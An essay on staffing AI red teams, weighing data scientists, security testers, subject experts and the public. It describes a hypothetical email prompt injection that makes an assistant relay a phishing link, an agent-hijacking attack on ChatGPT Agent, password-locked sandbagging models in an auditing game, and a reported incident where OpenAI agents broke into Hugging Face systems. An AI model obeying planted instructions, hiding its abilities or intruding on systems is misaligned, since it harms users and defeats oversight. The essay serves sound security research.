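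Suppose an AI judge flags 90% of real failures and 5% of acceptable responses. If the true failure rate is 2%, the measured rate will average 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%, or 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the flagged responses will be false alarms. A model that never failed would still have a 92% chance of being flagged at least once in 50 attempts. The team can correct for these errors if it has checked the judge against careful human labels, but it needs people who know to do this. Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI judges less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

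A judge's mistakes can also make two equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed against both models half the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, so the measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%.

They found a different problem in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 attempts and counted as successful if any of them seemed to work, while the second had only one attempt. A prompt that works just 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A red team that relied on such figures could easily pick the wrong tools or misjudge its fixes.

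Chouldechova and colleagues don't think every red-team exercise should produce a measurement. A single example may be enough when the purpose is to show that a failure is possible or to discover one nobody had thought of. The case for a data scientist is strongest when a company wants to compare models, decide whether a failure is common enough to delay a release, or find out whether a fix worked.

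### How NVIDIA combines the skills

NVIDIA's AI red team consists of data scientists and offensive security professionals, who specialise in authorised attacks. In an introduction to the team, NVIDIA divides the life of a machine learning system into phases, from the first idea through data collection, training, evaluation and release to retirement. A break-in at one phase can affect the others, so the team considers how to put security barriers between them. For example, engineers often save models in a file format that can run hidden code when someone opens it. A company can allow that format for research and require a safer one for released products.

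The framework also divides the testing into four parts, each of which a company could give to a different group.

| Part of the assessment | What testers look for | Who has the skills, according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | What the system consists of and how an attacker could reach it | Existing offensive security teams |
| Technical vulnerabilities | Conventional software flaws | Existing offensive security teams |
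| Model vulnerabilities | Adversarial examples, poisoning and ways to recover training data | Machine learning researchers |
| Harm and abuse | Harmful uses, bias and models that don't suit the place where people use them | Responsible AI teams |

NVIDIA prefers to put these skills on the same team or on neighbouring ones. It reports that its security staff have since contributed to academic papers and its data scientists have been credited with finding software vulnerabilities. The company calls the gain in effectiveness "undeniable" but gives no figures. Its practice scenarios suggest why the groups might need each other. In one, several models have trained on a dataset that turns out to contain personal information, and a customer is asking about it. The response requires both tracing where the data went and testing whether the models can reproduce it.

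The later posts listed on NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page, like the team's October 2025 findings, focus more on the software around the model. Security experts could do much of that work, though the posts may just reflect which products NVIDIA was testing at the time.

### Who has access to the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams prioritize simple techniques, because most attackers never see a model's weights and often don't need them. On this view, a machine learning engineer who spends a month calculating adversarial examples may be preparing for an attack that nobody will try.

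Defenders, however, often have the weights, and they need to know more than an attacker, who needs only one method that works. A company wants to know whether its model has a backdoor and what private text it has memorised, and the weights and training data can help answer both questions even if no attacker ever sees them. Several members of Microsoft's red team who had advised against relying on gradients later helped build the company's backdoor scanner. The scanner examines a model's internal activity without computing gradients, so the objection to gradient-based attacks doesn't apply to it.

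Access to the model can also improve measurement. If ordinary sampling turns up no harmful outputs, it cannot show that the failure rate is above zero. Nazeri and colleagues used a model's internal activity to steer it towards harmful answers, then added up the exact probabilities of the unsteered model producing those answers. The total is a guaranteed minimum for how often the prompt leads to harmful answers, even when the true rate is extremely small. Some attackers also have the weights, since anyone can download an open-weight model.

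This reply works best for companies that train their own models or use open-weight ones. A hospital that rents a model through an online service may have no more access than an outsider, and Microsoft notes that its scanner does not work on such models. The hospital's engineers could still examine the data they supplied for fine-tuning and the software that feeds records to the model. For the rest, the hospital would have to rely on the supplier, and it might do better to ask what tests the supplier has run than to hire a specialist in model internals. A data scientist would be useful in either case, because estimating a failure rate requires only prompts, responses and a sound way to label them. Labelling the missing allergies, for example, would mean asking a doctor which omissions could hurt a patient.

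## The case for subject experts, social scientists and the public

People who want subject experts, social scientists and members of the public on red teams argue that a team needs their knowledge before it starts testing, because it determines what the testers count. A doctor can say which omissions from a summary might hurt a patient, but someone must first decide that the team should look for omissions. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant copies the phrase "drug-seeking" from a ten-year-old note into every new summary. A data scientist who checks summaries against records would mark the phrase as accurate because it is in the record, and a security expert would find no attacker behind it. A nurse might know that colleagues take such a patient's pain less seriously, and the patient might know it from experience.

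### Who decides what counts as harm

Every failure rate depends on a definition of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly measures safety by the share of responses that the company's own policies allow. A high score shows that the model follows the policies, but not that the policies are right. For users under 18, OpenAI had to set limits on matters such as eating disorders and emotional reliance on a chatbot, and knowing how to train a model is not enough to decide what those limits should be.

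CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that companies predict what effects a model will have and choose their testers accordingly. A company that worries only about theft will hire people who are good at finding ways to steal. If they find any, the company's prediction will seem right, even though nobody will have looked for other problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a team's composition can change which risks it covers.

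*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* offers some evidence of how technical testers decide what to test and what counts as harm. It reports interviews with 22 people who had built or reused collections of test prompts. All had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from outside it. Those who reused a collection often adopted its definition of harm. One interviewee filled a dataset mostly with requests for illegal advice because they judged fake news about celebrities less serious. Another, who was collecting social stigmas to test, kept only those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A third couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law at home differed from the law where the research took place.

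Training in computer science was little help in making these choices. However, 15 of the 22 people interviewed were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the study is a better guide to academic research than to company red teams.

Asking experts to write a definition of harm may have a drawback. Feffer and colleagues found that some exercises never tell testers what a harmful response is, while others list categories with criteria for each. In their simulations, attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm explicitly, perhaps because a definition narrows the search. The evidence is thin, because the attackers were AI models and the instructions came from five real exercises that also differed in other ways.

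### The parallel with content moderation

In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) compared red teaming with the early years of content moderation on social media. Both cover much of the same material, including hate speech, harassment, self-harm and misinformation. Many social media companies first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge what was harmful, and an early rule of thumb was "Feel bad? Take it down".

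Employees felt bad about some harms more readily than others. Companies that started this way often underestimated the harms facing women, marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. They often learned what they had missed from users' complaints and critical press coverage. Gillespie and colleagues think AI companies could make the same mistakes if they settle questions of harm internally and by intuition.

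They also worry that a company's own testers may have little training in language, history, law or ethics, because employers seldom reward it. Testers who do have this training still work for the company whose product they are testing, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from raising concerns in public. Hiring a sociologist would help with the lack of training but not with the conflict of interest.

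The comparison is an argument from history, and Gillespie and colleagues did no new empirical research for it. It gives good reason to expect that skilled engineers will overlook harms to people unlike themselves, but it cannot show how many harms today's red teams overlook. Outsiders have had little opportunity to find out. The timing also differs somewhat, because social media companies mostly reacted to harms on services people were already using, whereas OpenAI consulted outside experts before it released GPT-4.

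### Judgements that Microsoft leaves to people

Microsoft's red team relies heavily on software, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against using it to replace people. An AI judge can usually recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content, but they think only a subject expert can accurately judge a response about medicine, cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

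One person interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* noted that a model asked how to build a bomb may reply with inaccurate or fictional instructions. A tester who specialises in jailbreaks might count that as a success, while an explosives expert would see that the instructions were useless. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) expect the need for experts to grow, because judging a more capable model's answers takes more knowledge.

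Bullwinkel and colleagues also want testers with cultural competence, though one of their results partly counts against this. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 language models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Although the final stage of training was only in English, the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. This suggests that a company may not need a full set of tests in every major language. The team could not say whether this holds for languages with much less training text.

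Translating a test also doesn't show whether people in another country would worry about the same things. Another interviewee described asking a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect the user's eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic about going blind, while the Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A tester who could read only one of these answers would have missed the different problem in the other.

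The remaining reason is emotional intelligence. Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to ask how people might interpret a response in different contexts, and whether it makes the testers themselves uncomfortable. Discomfort alone is a poor guide, since it is roughly the rule social media companies started with. Microsoft's more careful draft guidelines for conversations with people in distress describe scenarios to test, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and set out the possible effects on the user by severity. Specialists helped write them, so other testers can draw on that knowledge without an expert present.

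### Questions to ask before anyone builds the system

Majumdar and colleagues would involve policy experts, ethicists and subject experts long before there is a model to attack, because they think a team that tests only what a company has already built starts too late. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement) and propose questions for each.

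At inception, the red team would ask whether the hospital needs AI at all, whom the assistant would affect and what it must never do. A nurse might reply that doctors lack time to read records because the existing software is slow, which a language model would not fix. During design, the team would ask whether doctors might trust the summaries too much and stop opening the records. It would then check whether the training notes underrepresent some groups of patients. Development and deployment raise more technical questions, such as whether an update could fail halfway. Once the assistant is in use, the team would watch for a gradual decline in quality or growing bias. At retirement, the team would ask what happens to the stored data and to staff who have built their routines around the assistant.

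This approach can stop a bad idea at the first meeting, which costs far less than repairing a finished product. It also gives people without technical training something useful to do before anyone can run an attack. But Majumdar and colleagues only propose the approach and offer no trial comparing it with ordinary testing. They acknowledge that coordinating so many people would be difficult. A team that reviews everything from the business case to the disposal of old data may also duplicate the work of the hospital's existing safety and purchasing committees.

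### Whom developers have recruited

Developers have been recruiting subject experts for some years. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported that more than 350 people, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors, had tested the language model of the same name. They included experts in election fraud, social media misinformation, civil rights, law, policy, ethics and creative writing, as well as cybersecurity, software engineering and machine learning.

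Meta measured progress by how many prompts each tester could write in an hour that drew a forbidden response. For one version of the model, the average fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and repair, a considerable improvement. But a single average cannot show whether the civil rights specialists found anything the engineers would have missed.

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it used subject experts because the model's additional capabilities brought new kinds of risk. According to Gillespie and colleagues, more than 50 experts helped test GPT-4, but they came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. A team can therefore include many specialities and still draw most of its members from one or two of them.

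Ahmad and colleagues explain how OpenAI chooses outside testers. The company first asks who might be harmed, how, and by whom or what. For GPT-4, it prioritized natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading images and bias. The best mix of testers may also vary by age, gender, education, location and language.

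OpenAI hopes that outsiders will discover new risks, get around existing safeguards, supply specialist knowledge and give an independent opinion. Some of the published examples needed more specialist knowledge than others. Scientists helped assess how well OpenAI's o1 models could write protocols for biological experiments, which few other people could have done. Testers discovered that GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident. Anyone listening might have noticed that, so this example supports having more testers, or more varied ones, rather than experts in particular.

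For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI combined internal and external testing with automated attackers. Outside evaluators included Gray Swan, which makes automated red-teaming tools. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as critical, the highest level on its scale, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the assessment behind this rating included expert-led tests. The company needed experienced security researchers to understand what such a capable model could do, so in this case the subject experts and the security experts were the same people.

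Government guidance also favours mixed teams. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) includes a voluntary profile for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body. It links the quality of red teaming to the testers' background and expertise, and recommends teams that are diverse in both demography and discipline. For the best results, it advises, testers should know the field in which people will use the system and the social and cultural setting. NIST describes four kinds of team:

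- Members of the public draw on their own experience as likely users, and this kind of exercise can work better with large groups.
- Experts know a field such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity.
- A combined team can help when experts are scarce. For example, the public writes prompts and a few experts check or improve them.
- People and AI models can work together, which may cost less than using people alone.

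NIST also recommends analysing the results further before an organisation acts on them. This matters most for a public exercise, where a doctor might have to check hundreds of answers that look worrying but are medically harmless.

### Cost, vague findings and unpaid work

Outside experts are expensive. Ahmad and colleagues admit that smaller organisations may not be able to afford their kind of red teaming on a large scale, and suggest reusing what the testers find. After people discovered weaknesses in DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a much larger set of prompts modelled on theirs, and turned these into automatic tests. A company can rerun such tests cheaply on later versions. However, they cover only the kinds of harm that somebody has already found, so the company still needs people to look for new ones.

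Engineers may also object that subject experts' findings are too vague to fix. If a civil rights specialist reported that a chatbot is condescending to disabled users, an engineer might reasonably ask which prompt caused this and what a better reply would be. OpenAI asks testers to record the prompt and response, the type of risk, how severe it is and how they judged that. Its staff then check whether an existing policy covers the example. If none does, they have to decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. A finding that at first seems too vague may therefore reveal a gap in the policy, though someone still has to turn it into an instruction that engineers can test.

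Subject experts may also not know how to get past a model's safeguards. A psychiatrist who asks three polite questions and gets good answers might wrongly conclude that the chatbot is safe. *PersonaTeaming* presents a tool that builds attacks around the identity of an imagined user, which may be easier to grasp than a catalogue of attack techniques. Future research still needs to establish how useful it is to people without technical training. A simpler solution is to pair the psychiatrist with someone who attacks models professionally.

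Some critics suspect that companies recruit well-known experts mainly for their reputation. A company can advertise such names before a launch even if it changes little as a result, and Gillespie and colleagues note that it is unclear how many of the problems red teams find have been fixed. They add that companies sometimes offer outside experts prestige, free use of the model or job opportunities instead of money. Ahmad and colleagues warn that early access may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. Testers who hope to be invited back may also hesitate to criticise the company, which would weaken the independence that is one reason to use outsiders.

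People with less standing may get even less in return. Asking members of marginalised groups to explain how a product demeans them can be exploitative, especially if they volunteer and the company doesn't have to act on their answers. Companies may also rely unfairly on minority employees to supply the missing perspective. Fair pay, consent and support for testers who read distressing material would reduce these burdens but add to the cost. Public events spread the work among more people. More than 2,000 volunteers took part at DEF CON in 2023, where the organisers removed technical barriers so that people who couldn't program could join in. The event still depended on the AI companies for access to the models and for any repairs. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, lists who should take part among the unsettled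 questions in red teaming.

### Members or consultants

An organisation can make subject experts full members of its red team or consult them as needed. Microsoft's team includes members from other fields and also calls on specialists for particular operations. Google keeps content-abuse testing in a separate team, so its security specialists don't have to become experts on hate speech. But some failures involve both security and content abuse, such as a hidden instruction that makes a chatbot insult its user, and each team might assume that the other is checking for them.

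Consultation is cheaper and gives access to more fields, since no team can employ a specialist in every subject people might raise with a general-purpose chatbot. But consultants mostly answer the questions they are given. At OpenAI, internal staff usually decide first which areas to test, because they know the model best. Outside testers can then refine or widen the list, which gives them more influence than many consultants have. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* cites earlier research on companies that ask users or advocacy groups for their views without giving them any power over the decision.

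The argument about who defines harm is therefore more about authority over what gets tested than about who is on the team. A nurse who spends one afternoon with the hospital's team before it writes the test plan could add copied stigmatizing language, such as "drug-seeking", to the list of failures. If the hospital had already agreed to test only for missing allergies, a nurse who then joined the team full-time might notice that term in summary after summary and have nowhere to record it.

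## Whether one team needs both model knowledge and attack skills

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message comes from a scammer, who has added a paragraph in white text on a white background. It asks any AI reading the message to warn the user about an expiring password and include a link for renewing it. The assistant does so, and the worker clicks the link and types the password into a page that the scammer controls.

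Several pieces of software had a part in this. The mail server let the message through because it carried no virus and its link led to a website that the scammer had registered that morning, too recently to be on any list of dangerous sites. The assistant's software then converted the email to plain text, which removed the colours and made the hidden paragraph look like all the others. It placed the emails after the worker's request and sent everything to the model as one input. The model had been trained to follow instructions, and nothing in the input reliably separated the worker's instructions from a stranger's. Finally, the app turned the web address in the summary into a clickable link. The original email showed an unfamiliar sender, which might have made the worker suspicious, but the summary appeared in the company's own software with no sender.

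A security expert working alone would probably begin by noting that anyone who knows the worker's email address can put text in front of the model. The expert might recommend deleting invisible text before the model receives it and removing links from summaries. Those changes would stop this attack, but the scammer could put the same request in visible text at the bottom of a long newsletter and ask the assistant to include a phone number instead of a link. The scammer could also ask it to leave out a genuine warning from the worker's bank, which would leave nothing suspicious in the summary to remove. An expert who tried five such messages without success might conclude that the model was safe, even though it would have followed the instructions in a twentieth.

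A machine learning engineer working alone would recognise that the model cannot distinguish between instructions from different sources. The engineer might collect a few thousand emails with planted instructions, measure how often the model follows them, and train it further to ignore them. Even if this cut the rate from 30% to 1%, a scammer could easily send the message to 1,000 workers, and about ten of them would still get the false warning. An engineer who had tested only the model might also not know that the app displays clickable links or passes on text that people can't see.

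If the two worked together, the security expert could write new attacks against the retrained model, and the engineer could check whether it had learned to ignore strangers' instructions or only to recognise the old wording. They could also find faults in each other's fixes. If the security expert suggested blocking certain phrases, the engineer would point out that the same request might also work in Welsh. If the engineer suggested having a second model check each summary, the security expert would ask whether it also reads the email, because the scammer could then write instructions for both models. They would probably recommend retraining the model, limiting what the app does with its output, and repeating the whole test after every model update.

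OpenAI's web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent mode that can read pages, click links and type for the user. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI used both a newly trained model and stronger safeguards in the surrounding system to protect against instructions hidden in web content.

### An attack that needed both skills

US government testers have found a real attack that, like the invented email attack, depended on both kinds of knowledge. In July 2025, a team at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the team found two previously unknown security flaws in the product but at first thought that attackers could not exploit them because of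 other protections.

The testers then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection that takes control of an AI agent. The combination got past the protections about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach during that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

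A team with only conventional security skills might have recorded the two flaws as harmless, and a team that knew only how to hijack agents might never have found them. This is the best published example of why a team needs both kinds of skill, but it is a single case and the account comes from OpenAI, whose product failed. OpenAI describes the CAISI team as combining expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security, but does not say whether any one tester had both.

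### The argument for merging the two professions

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a paper by seven researchers, six of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of conventional security testing and that the two kinds of team should merge across the field. This could mean adding AI specialists to a security team or security experts to an AI team, so nobody would have to master both subjects.

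Their evidence that the professions are separate comes from a review that most of them also worked on, covering 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the conventional papers did. But none of the AI papers reported agreeing on scope and rules before the test, scanning the system, analysing it for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software flaws, all of which conventional teams did routinely.

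However, papers are an imperfect record of practice. Researchers usually publish what is new, which seldom includes routine work such as network scans. An academic who tests a language model in a laboratory may have no surrounding product to scan, and companies that test whole products often don't publish their results. Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA all had teams or partnerships that combined the skills before the Carnegie Mellon paper appeared in 2025, so the division in practice is probably less complete than the counts suggest. The counts are better evidence that the two research communities seldom learn from each other's publications than that practitioners work separately.

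Regardless of the counts, a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, is a poor imitation of an attacker, who would try both. Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. In the email assistant, for example, converting an email to plain text is harmless until a model reads the result. Developers can also build a secure system from insecure parts if they put the right controls around them. A team has to examine the whole system to judge either case.

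The researchers also think that merging would be cheaper than starting afresh, because security testers already have established methods and have adapted to earlier changes such as the internet and cloud computing. In *AI Red Teaming*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) similarly advised people who evaluate AI to build on more than four decades of experience in testing software.

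Others think AI is different enough to need its own institutions. They have proposed separate centres for reporting flaws in AI systems, and separate bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws) with different rules. They worry that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also describes AI red teaming as fundamentally different from traditional security practice, but it came from a company that sells AI security products and has a commercial reason to stress the difference.

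Many AI flaws have no complete fix. A programmer can often repair a conventional flaw by changing a few lines of code, but researchers have studied adversarial examples for over a decade and made little progress in preventing them. Security researchers usually report a flaw, wait for the repair and then publish the details, a routine that doesn't suit a flaw nobody can repair. The Carnegie Mellon researchers accept this but point out that conventional security has had the same problem. Spectre, a weakness in modern processors, has no general fix, so the industry blocks particular attacks and adds layers of defence.

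The researchers' main reply is that attackers will take whichever route is easiest, so the vulnerabilities of AI and ordinary software do not differ in kind, even if the systems do. This is a good reason to test models and software together, but a less convincing one for having a single set of institutions. The researchers mention a method for extracting training data that its discoverers reported to OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too. Better coordination might have prevented this, but a separate centre for AI flaws could also have passed on the warning. The reply also concerns only attackers. For harms such as damage to a user's mental health, the researchers advise security teams to consult psychologists or sociologists.

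### Who has the skills

Merging the teams would be easy if many people knew both subjects, but in 2020 few did. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, mostly large and mostly in fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. All the researchers worked at Microsoft, where Siva Kumar had founded the AI red team two years earlier.

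All 28 organisations considered the security of their AI systems important, but only five said they had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to protect their models. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing and malware.

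The interviews also revealed specific misunderstandings. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits were already hardened against attack, because they expected Google or Facebook to have tested their software for this. Some organisations that rented models expected the supplier to handle security. One engineer, by contrast, accepted that attackers could fool any system, but wanted to know how it would perform under attack and what the worst outcome would be. These findings predate ChatGPT and are dated, but they show how each group could reasonably think that someone else had dealt with the problem.

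In February 2026, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues returned to the question in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They cite several earlier studies with similar findings, including *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*, which is based on interviews with 21 practitioners. In their own first study, they surveyed 12 professionals and report that those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no significant difference.

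This is very weak evidence for putting security experts on every team. As printed in the questionnaire, the main question used to measure concern asks whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem". Someone could strongly agree without worrying about attacks. The statistical results are also fragile. The p-values, which give the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed, were 0.017 for work experience in security and 0.035 for education in it. Both are below the usual limit of 0.05, but the researchers ran six such tests, and a common correction for multiple tests lowers the limit to about 0.008, which neither result meets. Education in machine learning, at 0.056, only just missed the usual limit, so the contrast between the two backgrounds is smaller than it first appears. Many participants also had ties to Carnegie Mellon University.

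In the second study, 15 students at the university attempted two 15-minute hacking challenges. Ten specialised in information security and only two in AI. In the first challenge, the students had to feed a small model suitable sentences until it could sort them confidently into categories, and 12 succeeded. In the second, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it mistook one kind of cookie for something else, and none succeeded.

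These results don't establish that security students need training in machine learning to attack a model, because there was no group of machine learning students to compare them with and the second challenge may have been too hard for the time allowed. Nearly half of the students said that 15 minutes was too short, and those who wanted longer suggested about half an hour. Their earlier experience is more informative. Nine of the 15 had learned about attacks on websites from hacking contests like these, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning. People who enter security through such contests may therefore get little practice with models, but an employer could provide that practice.

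Neither study shows whether it is easier to teach security to an engineer or machine learning to a security expert. NVIDIA's experience suggests that the two can learn from each other when they work side by side. Which is easier probably also depends on the attack. Google's testers don't think prompt injection takes an advanced degree, and a security expert could learn to try it fairly quickly. Working out whether a model's training has hidden some unwanted behaviour is much harder to learn on the job.

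### What access to the model adds

Knowing how models work is of limited use to a tester who can only type questions into a chat window. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that outside examiners need more access than this. They distinguish white-box access to the network itself from outside-the-box access, which covers information about how developers trained and released the model, including code, data, documentation and internal test results.

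White-box access allows calculated attacks, and it also lets examiners study how the model reaches its answers and train it further to see what changes. Outside-the-box access helps them decide where to look. For example, an examiner who knew that the email assistant's training had included thousands of obedient replies to forwarded messages would test forwarded messages first. Casper and colleagues also want examiners to state what access they had, because readers can't otherwise tell how much to trust a clean result. A report that no hidden instructions worked is stronger evidence from a team that could retrain the model than from one that could only chat with it for an afternoon.

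*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing, but only as the minimum access examiners should have. Such testing works on any kind of model because the examiner doesn't need to know how the model is built. It is also easy to repeat and shows how the system behaves. An engineer who has studied the weights of the email assistant's model still has to run the finished product to learn whether a false link reaches the user. The two papers are compatible, since access to outputs can be necessary without being enough.

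Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how much additional access helps. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do, which could lead its developers to release it with too few safeguards. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic set up a contest between two groups of three or four people. The first group prepared five models, and the second had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models performed worse than they could on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the first group gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the second group.

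The format came from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025). Taylor and colleagues added the harmless models so that examiners could also fail by raising false alarms. This matters for a real team because a company learns nothing from a method that flags every model.

In the first phase the examiners had 160 hours between them. They could read the models' past answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a network's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers, mainly because they relied too much on the models' answers, where the planted habits looked suspicious. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagger across many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them, and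 the examiners struggled to tell which signals to trust.

In the second phase, the examiners had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test question brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, including the one the examiners had missed. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the examiners still got three of the five models wrong, slightly worse than they would have done on average by guessing.

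The results support giving examiners deeper access, but they also show that examiners still need judgement. The most successful method required someone who could train a model and interpret the change, which is work for a machine learning engineer. The examiners also had to anticipate that an opponent would plant false clues, which is closer to how a security expert thinks. However, the experiment didn't cleanly compare access levels, because the same people worked on the same models in both phases and so had a head start in the second. The main contest also included only five models, and their makers had trained them to deceive, which may have made them harder to catch than models that learn to deceive by accident.

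The UK AI Security Institute's work for OpenAI in 2025 was a less formal test of deeper access. Its team combined AI red-teaming techniques with biosecurity knowledge to look for jailbreaks that would reliably defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the team unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that detect misuse. It also switched off the system that would normally ban the testers' accounts.

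The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's software, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain the classifiers that detect harmful material. So even a test with a single narrow purpose exposed faults that different kinds of specialist had to fix. OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would not have such access and would find some of the failures much harder to discover. A company might give those failures lower priority, but it would still rather learn of them from a tester than from an attacker.

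### One team, two teams or outsiders

An organisation can combine the skills in one merged team, keep two teams that cooperate, or bring in outside specialists. In a merged team, a security expert who finds a flaw that seems useless to an attacker can ask a colleague whether a hijacked model could exploit it. CAISI's testers made this kind of connection. But one profession may dominate a merged team. If the manager and most of the members come from security, the team may keep choosing tests that suit them, and its one engineer may spend the year setting up their equipment.

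Two cooperating teams, as at Google, can each hire and train people in their own speciality, which suits a large company with enough work for both. The risk is that one team decides not to pass on something the other needs. If CAISI had split its work this way, the security team might never have mentioned two flaws that it considered unexploitable. Someone has to be responsible for testing the whole route from the attacker to the harm, and each team has to share weaknesses that it cannot exploit by itself.

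Outside specialists can bring rare skills and a more independent opinion, but what they find depends heavily on their contract. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models with their own methods since GPT-4. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved model versions, depending on what each assessment needs. Their work is more evaluation than attack, but it requires many of the same skills.

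| Organisation | What it examines | Main access and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Uses its own tools for analysing networks, and reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
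| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved models and records from that one run, within which METR sets its own priorities |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |

All four assessments concentrate on how models behave and how OpenAI trains, tests and monitors them. None of the published descriptions includes a search for ordinary flaws in the software around the models. OpenAI may well have other people looking for those flaws, but the gap matters because the agreements followed an incident in which its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To explain such an incident fully, investigators would need to know why the agents attempted the break-in and which security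 weaknesses allowed it to succeed.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment for the work and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

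Apollo's access to staff is also limited. It may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, unless it involves the company first. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

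Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for having the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article describes largely match those the assessors have published. The article reports that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) considers the four organisations good choices and their investigations valuable, but notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

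These limits affect outside model specialists more than they would an outside security expert. A security expert can learn a good deal without help by attacking the released product as a criminal would. Someone who wants to know whether training encouraged a model to deceive its developers needs records that only the developer has. Outsiders also need time to learn how a company works. Three researchers, two of them from METR, initially had two days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and eventually six.

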